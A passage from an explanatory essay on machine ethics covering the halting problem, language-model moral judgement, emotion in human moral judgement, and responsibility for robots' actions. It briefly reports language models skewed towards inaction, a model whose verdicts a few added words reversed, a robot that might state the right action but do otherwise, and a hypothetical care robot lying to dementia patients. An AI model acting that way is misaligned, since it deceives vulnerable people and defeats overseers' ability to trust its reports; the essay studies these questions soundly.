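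Winfield's method would help here, since a simulation of going straight would show the cans falling. It would not help with Briggs's next problem, deception. The operator tells the robot that its camera is faulty and the red tower is really green. Once the robot can check its own camera, the operator says instead that the owner has given him the tower. If the designers make the robot stop believing anyone who gives it a forbidden order, it also stops listening to people who forgot which tower was which. To tell a liar from someone who has made a mistake, the robot needs a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend. Briggs thinks nothing in principle prevents a machine from having one, though it may take a long time to build.

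The Andersons have a partial answer. In *Towards Moral Machines*, Susan Leigh Anderson says that for the foreseeable future robots will work in limited settings where only a few features matter morally. She would also apply the ethical principle to everything a robot does, so that it never has to decide whether a situation is a moral one. This works well for a machine that only gives out medicine reminders. But the robot still needs the right scores to apply the principle correctly. If it does not notice that a patient is too frightened to refuse, it will score her autonomy too high and respect a decision she did not freely make.

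### The argument from the halting problem

Some researchers argue that no computer can make certain moral choices, however much information it has. They start from Alan Turing's result that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist.

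Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, turn this into a moral problem. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software to control a railway switch, along with its complete source code. The software might contain a hidden instruction to send a train into a group of workers. A robot has to decide whether to release her or keep her in custody. The argument runs roughly as follows:

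1. The robot should release her if the software can never send a train at the workers, and should detain her otherwise.
2. The source code settles which is the case, so the robot has all the information it needs.
3. No algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will ever carry out a particular instruction.
4. The robot decides by following an algorithm.
5. So for some programs she might deliver, the robot will make the wrong choice or never reach one.

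The mathematics is sound, and the third step holds even if the engineer promises that her software always finishes quickly. But the argument shows only that every robot would fail on some program, which may be a different program for each robot. For any particular program, one of the two answers is correct, and some robot would give it. Strictly speaking, then, no single moral choice is undecidable, and the term applies only to the infinite collection of all such choices.

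A time limit also changes the problem, because a robot that has to answer within an hour can always stop and fall back on a default. The default may be wrong, but the robot's designers can choose which kind of mistake it makes. For example, they could have it reject any software that comes without a proof of safety. A computer can reliably check a finished proof, even if no computer could always find one. The robot would reject some harmless software, but it would accept nothing that could send a train at the workers, as long as the proofs covered that danger. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend that manufacturers of intelligent machines supply such proofs.

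Many moral rules are also too simple for the problem to arise. The curtain rule depends on three facts that are each either true or false, so a program can check all eight combinations. The logic in Bringsjord's hospital example is decidable too, which means that an algorithm can always determine whether a conclusion follows, though it might take a long time.

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues that machines that learn their moral principles from data are not moral agents. He leaves open whether the argument also covers machines with written rules. He imagines a military drone on its way to bomb an airbase when civilians gather near the target. He argues that, because of the halting problem, no checking program could guarantee that the drone will finish reconsidering. The drone might bomb the base because it was still calculating. He concludes that it is not a moral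 agent, since a moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation.

But the halting problem only rules out a checker that works for all possible programs. Engineers can often prove that one particular program will finish, especially if they designed it to do so. Learning systems are among the easier cases, because a typical neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each output. The fault in Passamonti's drone is that it attacks by default. If it broke off the attack whenever its calculations ran too long, the civilians would be safe.

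Humans have limits too. People sometimes freeze in emergencies, although Passamonti says a human operator would always make a decision. Englert and his co-authors do not say whether a human guard could always judge the engineer's software correctly, and there is no known method by which people could. If a guard who misjudges the software is still a moral agent, a robot cannot be disqualified for making the same mistake.

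### Moral judgement learned from text

Large language models can give a moral verdict on almost any situation described to them. An early example was Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021 after training it on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. People agreed with more than 90% of its verdicts in the researchers' tests. But members of the public soon found that a few extra words could reverse its answers, and that it approved of genocide "if it makes everybody happy".

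Later models, which learned from far more text, handle clear cases better. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave 28 models more than 1,300 scenarios. Most models chose the better action when it was clear, and most showed uncertainty when the right choice was open to dispute. Some showed uncertainty even in the clear cases because their answers varied with the wording of the question.

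Cheung, Maier and Lieder found a more systematic problem when they compared several leading language models of the time with a representative sample of Americans (*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, 2025). In moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so a model might say no both when asked whether to act and when asked whether to refrain. The researchers traced these biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

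This seems to conflict with Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's more recent finding that the best models are more consistent than most people when the wording changes. Newer models may have improved, or the two findings may concern different kinds of wording change. A model can answer consistently across paraphrases and still lean towards "no". Anyone who uses a model to guide a robot should test for both consistency and this bias, since a bias towards inaction could keep the robot from rescuing the toddler in the stream.

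Google DeepMind's AutoRT system, announced in January 2024, used a language model to suggest tasks for a group of robots and then check those tasks against a "robot constitution" in plain English. The constitution's first rules were based on Asimov's laws, and others ruled out tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. As further safeguards, the robots stopped if the force on their joints got too high, and a human supervisor with an off switch kept them in view.

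In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at the company had models write such constitutions. A model drafts rules from examples of dangerous situations, then looks for cases in which a rule would give a bad result and amends it. Experts added exceptions to the curtain rule in a similar way, but here a model thinks of the exceptions. The researchers also released ASIMOV, a set of tests based partly on hospital reports of injuries. The best of these constitutions led to the answer that people preferred in 84.3% of cases, a higher rate than with constitutions written by people or with none.

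ASIMOV 2.0, from September 2025, adds realistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes dangerous. It tests whether a model detects the danger, when it would step in, and whether it stays within the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much the robot can lift. Intuition first has to pick out the relevant detail in a scene, and these tests come much closer to requiring that than a written list of facts does. But they mostly concern physical injury, and a model could do well on them and still fail to detect an insult or a broken promise.

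A robot like this only partly follows Welsh's design. It runs on a digital computer, so it manipulates symbols in the wide sense, and people can read its constitution. But it derives its duties from the constitution with a neural network of billions of learned numbers instead of logic, and the network may interpret "harm" differently in two similar cases. Engineers can inspect the rules but cannot give the proof Bringsjord wanted, that the robot will follow them. However, the robot might infer that the resident by the window needs a dressing gown, although nobody wrote a rule about builders.

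Whether this counts as moral intuition depends partly on the definition. A useful definition is the ability to quickly recognise what matters in an unfamiliar case without working through stated rules. Language models can often do this, so in this functional sense they have something like moral intuition. Defining intuition only as judging without conscious reasoning is less useful, because even Welsh's step-by-step proofs would then qualify in a machine that has no consciousness.

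Language models learned from people, as the Andersons' systems did, but from far more of them. This exposes the models to far more situations than any expert could list, but makes their mistakes harder to trace. When one of the Andersons' principles gives a bad answer, they can find the training case behind it and ask the ethicist to reconsider. A language model can also give reasons for a verdict, but these may not describe how it reached that verdict.

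## Whether moral judgement in people depends on feeling

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that the reasons people give for their moral verdicts usually do not describe how they reached them. In his social intuitionist model, a verdict usually comes first, as a quick intuition, and people then reason mostly to justify it to others. If such intuitions are feelings, a robot without feelings would lack the main source of human moral judgement, and people with blunted feelings should judge badly. Evidence that these people judge well would strengthen the case for moral machines that do not feel.

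### Disgust and reasoning in healthy people

Haidt and his colleagues told students about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and never tell anyone. Many students said this was wrong because of inbreeding or emotional harm, although the story had ruled both out. Some eventually said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. In 2015, Royzman, Kim and Leeman questioned people about the same story and found that most did not believe the sex would be harmless, so their reasons for condemning it were better than they had seemed.

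Even if Haidt is right, a quick verdict need not depend on feeling. A more direct test is to change what people feel and see whether their verdicts change. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz tried this in 2011 by giving 57 people a drink and asking them how wrong various acts were. (Prinz is the philosopher who thinks moral judgements are dispositions to feel.) People who had a bitter drink judged the acts much more harshly than people who had water or something sweet. But when eleven groups of researchers repeated the experiment with 1,137 people, they found no significant effect.

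Landy and Goodwin combined many experiments of this kind in 2015, including some that used foul smells or unpleasant films. On average, disgust made verdicts harsher by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and even that small effect disappeared once they allowed for unpublished studies that had found nothing. In these experiments, the disgust had nothing to do with the acts people were judging. Disgust at the act itself might still matter, but researchers can't easily add or remove it.

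The psychologist Joshua Greene gives feeling a more limited role. In Footbridge, a variant of the trolley problem, the only way to save five people is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people who would divert the trolley in Switch would not push the man. In 2001, Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered such dilemmas, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was "personal", as in Footbridge. According to Greene's dual-process theory, people have an automatic emotional response against pushing the man, but use slower reasoning to compare the number of lives. He likens these two processes to a camera's automatic settings and manual mode.

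If so, anything that hinders slow reasoning, such as a time limit or a string of digits to remember, should make people less willing to push. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled experiments that tried this and found no significant effect, even in personal dilemmas. This undermines an important line of evidence for the theory. Brain scans cannot replace that evidence, because activity in emotional areas may be a result of a judgement rather than its cause. Studies of patients who have lost some of their emotional responses provide a better test.

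### Injuries that blunt social emotion

People who injure both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, often keep their intelligence but lose much of their compassion, shame and guilt. Antonio Damasio, one of the neuroscientists who later proposed vulnerable machines, described such a patient in *Descartes' Error* (1994). After surgeons removed a brain tumour, Elliot, as Damasio calls him, still did well on tests of intelligence, memory and moral reasoning. But he lost his job, savings and marriage, and he could spend hours choosing a restaurant.

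Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, examined how six patients with this kind of injury judge moral dilemmas. They compared the patients with 12 people who had injuries elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. All six patients responded abnormally weakly to emotionally charged pictures, as measured by sweating, and five had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Everyone answered 50 short scenarios, 32 of them moral. The patients differed from the others on only one kind:

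| Kind of dilemma | Example | How the patients answered |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal (11) | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | Much like the others |
| Personal, with an easy answer (8) | Abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | All said no, as almost everyone else did |
| Personal, with a hard answer (13) | Smothering a baby to save several people | Said yes more often than both comparison groups |

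In the hard cases, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy people. For example, if 40% of healthy people said yes to a dilemma, about 76% of patients would. There were only six patients, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

Koenigs and colleagues conclude that emotion is necessary for normal judgement in these hard cases, but not for moral judgement in general. They suggest that the patients fall back on explicit norms, such as that it is better to save more people and wrong to hurt anyone. This gives some support to Welsh's approach, since the patients, who seem to rely on rules, agreed with everyone else in most of the dilemmas. The hard cases do not clearly count against it either, because "normal" here means only what most people say, and a utilitarian philosopher with a healthy brain might give the same answers as the patients.

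Other evidence suggests that emotional responses do influence these verdicts. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people who sweat more in response to such dilemmas are less likely to endorse harming one person for the greater good. Patients with ventromedial injuries do not show this response before they endorse the harm. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure best known for its role in memory, were more emotionally aroused than healthy people and less willing to sacrifice anyone.

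Ventromedial patients do, however, seem to have some feelings. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with this injury refuse unfair offers more often than other people, apparently because they get angry. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a general loss of emotional response cannot easily explain both these refusals and the patients' moral judgements. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, suggest that the region helps to regulate emotion. If they are right, these patients are better evidence of how poorly regulated emotion affects moral judgement than of how a lack of emotion does.

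*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of brain injury studies, reports that patients with ventromedial injuries also tend to overlook intentions and judge mainly by outcomes. This mistake is harder to defend. Most people condemn a woman who puts what she thinks is poison in a friend's coffee, even if it turns out to be sugar, because she meant to kill. Blunted feeling may be partly responsible for the patients' mistake, but the review suggests that they also have trouble considering anything that is not in front of them. A robot could store the woman's intention as a fact and apply a rule to it without this difficulty, provided it could work out what she intended.

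### Psychopathic offenders

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose symptoms include callousness, lying and a lack of remorse. Clinicians usually assess it in prisons with a 20-item checklist that gives a score out of 40, and many use 30 as the threshold for diagnosis. Some philosophers have cited psychopathic people as evidence that moral judgement requires empathy.

Much of this confidence goes back to a 1995 study by the psychologist James Blair. Children as young as three can tell a moral wrong from a breach of convention. They say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting another child is wrong whatever the teacher says. Blair gave a similar task to ten psychopathic men in a secure psychiatric institution. Sackris points out in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that only six of them failed to draw the distinction as other people do. Those six treated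 breaches of convention as moral wrongs, which was the opposite of the error Blair expected, and they may have done so because they were locked up and wanted to sound as moral as possible.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl used a forced-choice version of the task, which makes it harder to impress the researchers by condemning everything. Total psychopathy score did not predict performance among their 109 offenders. In *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (2010), Dolan and Fullam likewise found no difference under normal rules among 115 teenage offenders, though those with the highest scores tended to judge both kinds of act more permissible. Sackris says every attempt to repeat Blair's result has failed, which is slightly too strong because some components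 of the psychopathy score did predict performance in Aharoni's study. Even so, Blair's six men are not enough evidence to support a theory of moral judgement.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, found a similar result with trolley-style dilemmas. They gave 21 of the dilemmas that Koenigs's team had used to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. In a separate stress test, the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders. Yet the three groups' answers to the dilemmas did not differ significantly, and all three judged personal harms less acceptable than impersonal ones.

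The researchers conclude that emotional processes are not necessary for judging such dilemmas. But fourteen men are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and in four dilemmas the psychopathic men said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the others. The dilemmas did not measure how much anyone cared, so the second half of the paper's title is an interpretation of the men's behaviour.

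Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in total. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to sacrificial dilemmas and 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in answers to the dilemmas and about 1% of the variation in moral reasoning. Most people with many psychopathic traits therefore judge much as others do on these tests.

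In a standard dilemma, though, someone who would push the man off the footbridge may care a great deal about the five people or very little about the rule against killing, and the answer alone may not show which. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews a method that separates these motives by changing the dilemmas, for instance so that the harm outweighs the benefit. People who still approve of the harm cannot be doing so to save more lives. With this method, researchers have repeatedly found that people with more psychopathic traits give less weight to moral norms. One such study asked some participants for their own view and others for society's, and the results suggest that psychopathic traits are associated with differences in both.

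The wording of the question also affects the answers. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable. In the brain-injury study, Koenigs and colleagues asked only "Would you...?", so their patients may have differed in what they would choose rather than in what they thought right.

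A more basic problem with using psychopathic people as a test is that they may not lack empathy. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review by Larsen, McLaren and colleagues of 66 studies with 5,711 participants. Of the 1,672 effects those studies reported, 89% were not statistically significant. Counting significant results can miss a small but real difference, and some of the tests were poor measures of empathy. However, studies with more statistical power found proportionally fewer differences, whereas a real deficit would produce the opposite pattern.

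If Larsen and colleagues are right, psychopathy offers little support to either opponents or defenders of unfeeling machines. Opponents can no longer cite psychopathic people as evidence that moral judgement requires empathy, and defenders cannot cite those people's nearly normal answers as evidence that it doesn't.

### Autism and conscience

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett made a different comparison in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002). She argued roughly as follows:

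1. If moral agency depended on empathy, people with severely reduced empathy would be poor moral agents.
2. Autistic people have severely reduced empathy.
3. Many autistic people are conscientious and want very much to do the right thing.
4. So moral agency does not depend on empathy.

Kennett thinks Kant explains moral judgement in autistic people better than Hume does. On her account, an autistic woman who finds other people's reactions baffling can still see that their interests give her reasons to act, and can work out from principles what she owes them. Kennett thinks the woman's concern to act on reasons is what matters, and that psychopathic people lack this concern.

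The third step is true, but the second is too broad, though it reflects what many psychologists believed at the time. Autistic people vary a great deal, but on average they have more difficulty with cognitive than with affective empathy. In 2010, Jones, Happé and colleagues compared autistic boys with boys who had psychopathic tendencies. The autistic boys found it harder to work out what other people were thinking, but they cared about victims' feelings. The boys with psychopathic tendencies had less trouble working out what others were thinking but cared less about victims' feelings. Some autistic people report that other people's distress overwhelms them.

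Autistic people's difficulty with cognitive empathy is partly mutual, because people who are not autistic also often misread autistic people. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton calls this the "double empathy problem". Some of the apparent difference in empathy also comes from alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. Alexithymia is more common among autistic people, but many of them do not have it.

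Alexithymia seems to affect moral choices separately from autism. Patil and colleagues reported in 2016 that autistic adults gave a normal pattern of answers to emotionally charged dilemmas, but that autistic traits were associated with less willingness to sacrifice someone and alexithymia with more. PsyPost's *How psychopathy connects alexithymia to decisions that sacrifice others* describes a study of 238 students in Turkey in which alexithymia was also related to utilitarian choices in personal dilemmas, but not in impersonal ones. These findings are correlations, but they are consistent with the results from ventromedial patients.

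Kennett's argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that someone can be thoroughly conscientious while finding other people hard to read. We can conclude little from it about a robot that does not feel, because autistic people have feelings, including moral ones. A robot that was good at reading faces but felt nothing would be almost the opposite of the people Kennett had in mind. The philosopher Victoria McGeer replied to Kennett that the conscientiousness she describes may come from strong feelings, such as a passion for order and fairness.

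### From patients to robots

No one in these studies lacks feeling altogether. Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage get angry, and psychopathic offenders dislike electric shocks, even if the threat of one alarms them less than it does other people. Their judgement may depend on the feelings they still have, so good results from them do not show that a being with no feelings would do as well.

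Koenigs's six patients were also all injured as adults, so they had grown up with ordinary guilt and sympathy, among people who felt the same, and had years to learn from those feelings. Injuries in childhood seem to do more damage. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, injury to this region before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. Patients injured as adults reject selfish acts that harm someone, such as killing an annoying boss, but Taber-Thomas and colleagues reported in 2014 that people injured early were more willing than others to endorse them.

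This is probably the best evidence from people against unfeeling moral machines, because it suggests that children need certain feelings to acquire sound moral judgement. But the groups studied are small, since such injuries are rare, and a robot does not have to learn as a child does. Welsh gave his robot a finished set of duties, and language models learn from text by people who have felt guilt and sympathy. Either kind of machine might reach good verdicts by drawing on people's feelings, much as an adult patient may rely on feelings from before the injury. The evidence gives more reason to doubt a machine that had to work out morality from its own experience alone.

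Some psychopathic people may make moral judgements somewhat as Welsh's robot does. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* points out that people can answer a trolley dilemma just by knowing that killing is forbidden and that five is more than one. It cites brain scans suggesting that people high in psychopathy rely more on abstract reasoning and stored knowledge, while others rely more on emotion. These scans should be interpreted cautiously because studies of psychopathy and the brain often conflict. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) found mostly no relationship between psychopathy and the part of the brain that includes the ventromedial region.

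A person can also judge well and still not act on the judgement. Elliot could say what someone ought to do, but his own decisions ruined him. Some theorists explain such cases by treating feelings as information about how good or bad each option is. Without that information, Sackris argues, people would have trouble with every decision, including what to eat and wear, which describes Elliot well but not most psychopathic people. Welsh's robot gets this information from tiers and moral force instead. It may rank its duties wrongly, but it always acts on the ranking, so it cannot identify the right action and then fail to do it for lack of motivation. A robot that runs on a language model might describe the right action when asked and then do something else, so engineers who want to know whether it is safe have to watch what it does as well as question it.

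In *Moral Appearances* (2010), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh considers the worry that robots that follow rules without emotions would be "psychopathic" and therefore dangerous. He suggests that engineers might instead build robots that learn to *appear* emotional and fully moral. He argues that this is less troubling than it sounds, because people also rely on appearances when they judge one another's feelings.

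The evidence on psychopathy weakens the comparison between psychopathic people and robots that do not feel. If psychopathic people mostly make ordinary moral judgements, the danger some of them pose comes largely from self-interest and poor self-control, which a robot need not share. The comparison is more convincing in cases that no rule covers. A person may recoil from a new kind of cruelty without having a rule against it, but a robot that only follows rules would have nothing to hold it back. The appearance of emotion would not help, since a robot could look horrified and still carry on.

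In *Psychopathic Killer Robots!*, Novelli uses the comparison as a test for feeling. He argues that if people who lack certain feelings fail at a task, a machine's reliable success at it is evidence that the machine has those feelings. The machine would then be a moral patient, or at least people would have good reason to treat it as one. His main example is moral language. He cites the psychologist Robert Hare's case of a prisoner who said that the man he had murdered had benefited by learning "a hard lesson about life". Novelli thinks psychopathic people talk like this because moral words carry no feeling for them.

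Novelli argues that a machine could not fake competence for long with an enormous table of prepared replies. He calculates that the largest table the physical universe allows would cover only about 37 seconds of conversation. He also cites a Google chatbot from 2015 which, when asked what was immoral, replied "the fact that you have a child". He concludes that the machines of the time showed no sign of feeling.

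Current language models use moral words competently, so by Novelli's test there is now some evidence that they feel. But they are not tables of replies, and as far as anyone knows they do not have feelings. They learned to use moral words from people who have feelings, and the test does not rule out competence acquired in this way. The test also relies on the assumption that a machine must do a task the way people do it. Someone who goes blind can no longer read a printed page, but a scanner can read one without seeing it.

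Novelli also relies on Blair's 1995 study to claim that psychopathic people consistently fail moral tests, but later research does not support this claim. A better version of his proposal would need a task that people reliably fail when they lack a particular feeling, and a machine that had not learned the answers from people who have that feeling. If a machine passed such a test, Novelli's practical conclusion would deserve attention. Armies want robots to replace soldiers in danger, and hospitals want robot doctors that never need rest, but if good moral judgement were evidence of feeling, the robots best suited to this work would be the ones that people had most reason to protect.

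## Who answers for the decision, and how people take it

Welsh's robot decides what to do, but he thinks that he or the company that hired him, not the robot, is responsible for its actions, and that an insurance scheme should cover the cost. He told Bartneck that the robot is autonomous only in the roboticist's sense that no human operator is choosing for it at the time. He assigns responsibility the same way for machines that learn. If he trained a neural network to sort acts into right and wrong, he would be responsible for the training data, the network's design and checking that it was fit for the job.

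### What answering for an act involves

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, writes that calling someone responsible can mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is a proper target for resentment, gratitude, blame or praise.

Welsh's robot could give a limited explanation of its decision. Asked why it went into the stream, it could print the steps that led from the sensor readings to the duty. Winfield's robot, which he calls an "ethical zombie", cannot do this. But neither robot is a sensible target for resentment. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argue that there is no point in holding something responsible if other people's reactions cannot affect it, physically or mentally. They don't think this capacity is enough for moral responsibility, since dogs have it and nobody holds a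 dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

When engineers correct a robot that has done wrong, or the robot adjusts itself after a penalty signal, as some can, this is more like repairing a car's brakes than reproaching its driver. Welsh has a good case on this point, and it doesn't count against his claim that the robot judges. His comparison with a puppet is less convincing, because a robot, unlike a puppet moved by hand, may do something that nobody intended.

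### When nobody foresaw the act

Matthias thinks that learning machines break the usual link between people and what their machines do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over what happens.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions pass control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
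3. A machine that goes on learning in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its user can predict everything it will do.
4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for some of the things it does.

Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. In one of his examples, an imaginary, more advanced version of Sony's robot dog, AIBO, learns that galloping saves its battery and gallops into a small child. The maker never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. Matthias does not think society can realistically give up learning machines, so he concludes that morality and law will have to deal with the gap.

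Welsh's design is less exposed to this problem than most. Matthias points out that engineers can read and correct a program's explicit rules, but can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it. The gap would therefore arise mainly where a network turns camera images into symbols, and it would be wider in a robot that uses a language model to plan. Readable rules can still have unexpected results, though. Somebody had to imagine the truck full of letters to discover that a rule for adding up points could lead a robot to abandon children.

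Lauwaert and Oimann reply that people can be responsible for things they do not control. Suppose a man with epilepsy drives to work, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car then and could not have known a seizure was coming. But he knew one was possible and chose to drive anyway, so most people would hold him responsible. Similarly, someone who uses an autonomous car cannot predict a particular crash but knows that such cars can hit cyclists.

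This answer works well for the robot dog. Anyone who sells a toy that runs around small children can foresee a collision and limit its speed, even though nobody could have predicted the gallop. The answer is less fair to users, because the owner of a self-driving car knows very little about its software, while the man with epilepsy knows his own condition. The car's maker knows far more than the owner and should usually bear more of the responsibility.

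Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap in responsibility may remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm. For example, a care robot might learn that widows with dementia settle down sooner if it tells them their husbands are on the way home. The first maker whose robot did this might have a fair excuse, but the next would not, because the risk would be known.

Blame is only part of what people want after a harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can fail separately:

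| Kind | What it involves | How AI can leave a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong | Nobody could individually have predicted or prevented a crash |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor cannot explain a diagnosis to her patient |
| Public accountability | Officials explaining their actions to the public | A government relies on a private company's software, which outsiders cannot easily examine |
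| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and promote shared goals | Engineers consider only the technical benefits |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that machine learning did not create all of these gaps. Large organisations have long produced harms through many small contributions, none of which seems bad enough to blame anyone for.

### Paying for harm and blaming someone for it

Insurance is the simplest remedy. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, discuss a proposal to charge all users of self-driving cars a compulsory tax or premium to cover the risks these cars impose on others. They also compare a robot's owner to a dog's owner, who may be responsible for a bite despite not fully controlling the dog. They think developers, owners and users will often share responsibility for a robot. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary people similarly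 spread responsibility across the people and machines involved.

These arrangements can compensate a victim without identifying a wrongdoer. People often still want a particular person punished, and the philosopher John Danaher calls this mismatch a "retribution gap".

The aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe shows how most of the blame can fall on the person nearest the crash, even when many people share responsibility. Uber settled with the woman's family within weeks. In 2019, prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator had been watching her phone, so she deserved some blame. But other people had chosen to make the car wait a second before braking hard, and none of them faced charges.

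Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on liability law alone. A rich company may pay the damages and carry on, and the law seldom covers risky work that has not yet provably hurt anyone. They would also give people duties in advance. If a manager knows that a car's behaviour is unpredictable and still puts it on the road, others can fairly blame her for what follows, even if no one can explain the crash. This approach assigns responsibility by role, and it suits Welsh's position because it depends on what people knew when they released the machine.

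The law in 2026 is broadly consistent with Welsh's view that the machine is not responsible for what it does. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, treats AI systems as objects, as it does dogs. Courts look at what the driver, the manufacturer and others in the supply chain did. In August 2025, for example, a Florida jury assigned about two thirds of the fault for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot to the driver and one third to Tesla.

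Foreseeability matters in law as well as in philosophy. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on which risks people could foresee and what precautions they took. The European Union's revised product liability directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, goes further for defective products. It covers software and does not require victims to prove negligence. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after its sale, so makers will find it harder to use that learning as an excuse.

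Responsibility is harder to assign in criminal law because serious crimes usually require intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent might commit a crime for which nobody is responsible, because the agent is not a legal person and its developer could not predict what it would do.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to hold such a system itself accountable, or its owner if it has one. Courts already fine companies regularly, although companies feel nothing, but those fines work because shareholders and managers want to keep the money. A robot with its own bank account could compensate a victim, but taking its money would deter it only if it were designed to protect its funds. Even then, the robot would not be blameworthy in Welsh's sense.

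### Whether anyone should build moral machines

If people have to answer for the robot anyway, they might prefer to make the moral decisions themselves. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the reasons machine ethicists give for their work and reject them all.

One of those reasons is that moral machines are inevitable, because robots are moving into hospitals, care homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally important setting without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, an AI that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack. The operator still decides what to do. Another reason is that moral machines would do less harm. But machines can prevent harm without reasoning about ethics, as lift doors do when their sensors stop them closing on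 people.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are also sceptical about robots that refuse immoral orders. Suppose a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner, but her car detects alcohol on her breath and will not start. A rule that is usually sensible has stopped her from getting away. They also fear that people would lose moral skills by handing decisions over to machines, even if the machines reasoned better than people. They want engineers to call their products "safe robots", and they propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

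Formosa and Ryan answer that safety is sometimes not enough. A merely safe robot would not push a toddler into a stream, but it would not rescue one either. A robot nurse with too little medicine for everyone has to put one patient's safety before another's. If a patient refuses a pill, the safest course may be to insist, but this ignores the patient's right to decide. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could leave the last two cases to a human nurse, but no human can take over when a car has half a second to act or when only the robot is near the stream.

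Poulsen and colleagues defend research on moral machines in their joint reply, but they disagree about using them. Most of their answers are practical, apart from Neely's Kantian point about feeling. Poulsen wants care robots to adapt to each patient's values, partly because there are too few human carers. He would not want a surgical robot to do this, because ethical deliberation during an operation could injure someone.

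Winfield values the research as science but doubts that anyone should use the results. He explains in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) that people can change explicit ethical rules for bad purposes.

The moratorium covers only sales, so it would not affect Winfield's laboratory work. The disagreement is therefore about products, and much of it depends on what the robot is for. The case for moral reasoning is fairly strong for a robot that may have to rescue someone and very weak for a vacuum cleaner.

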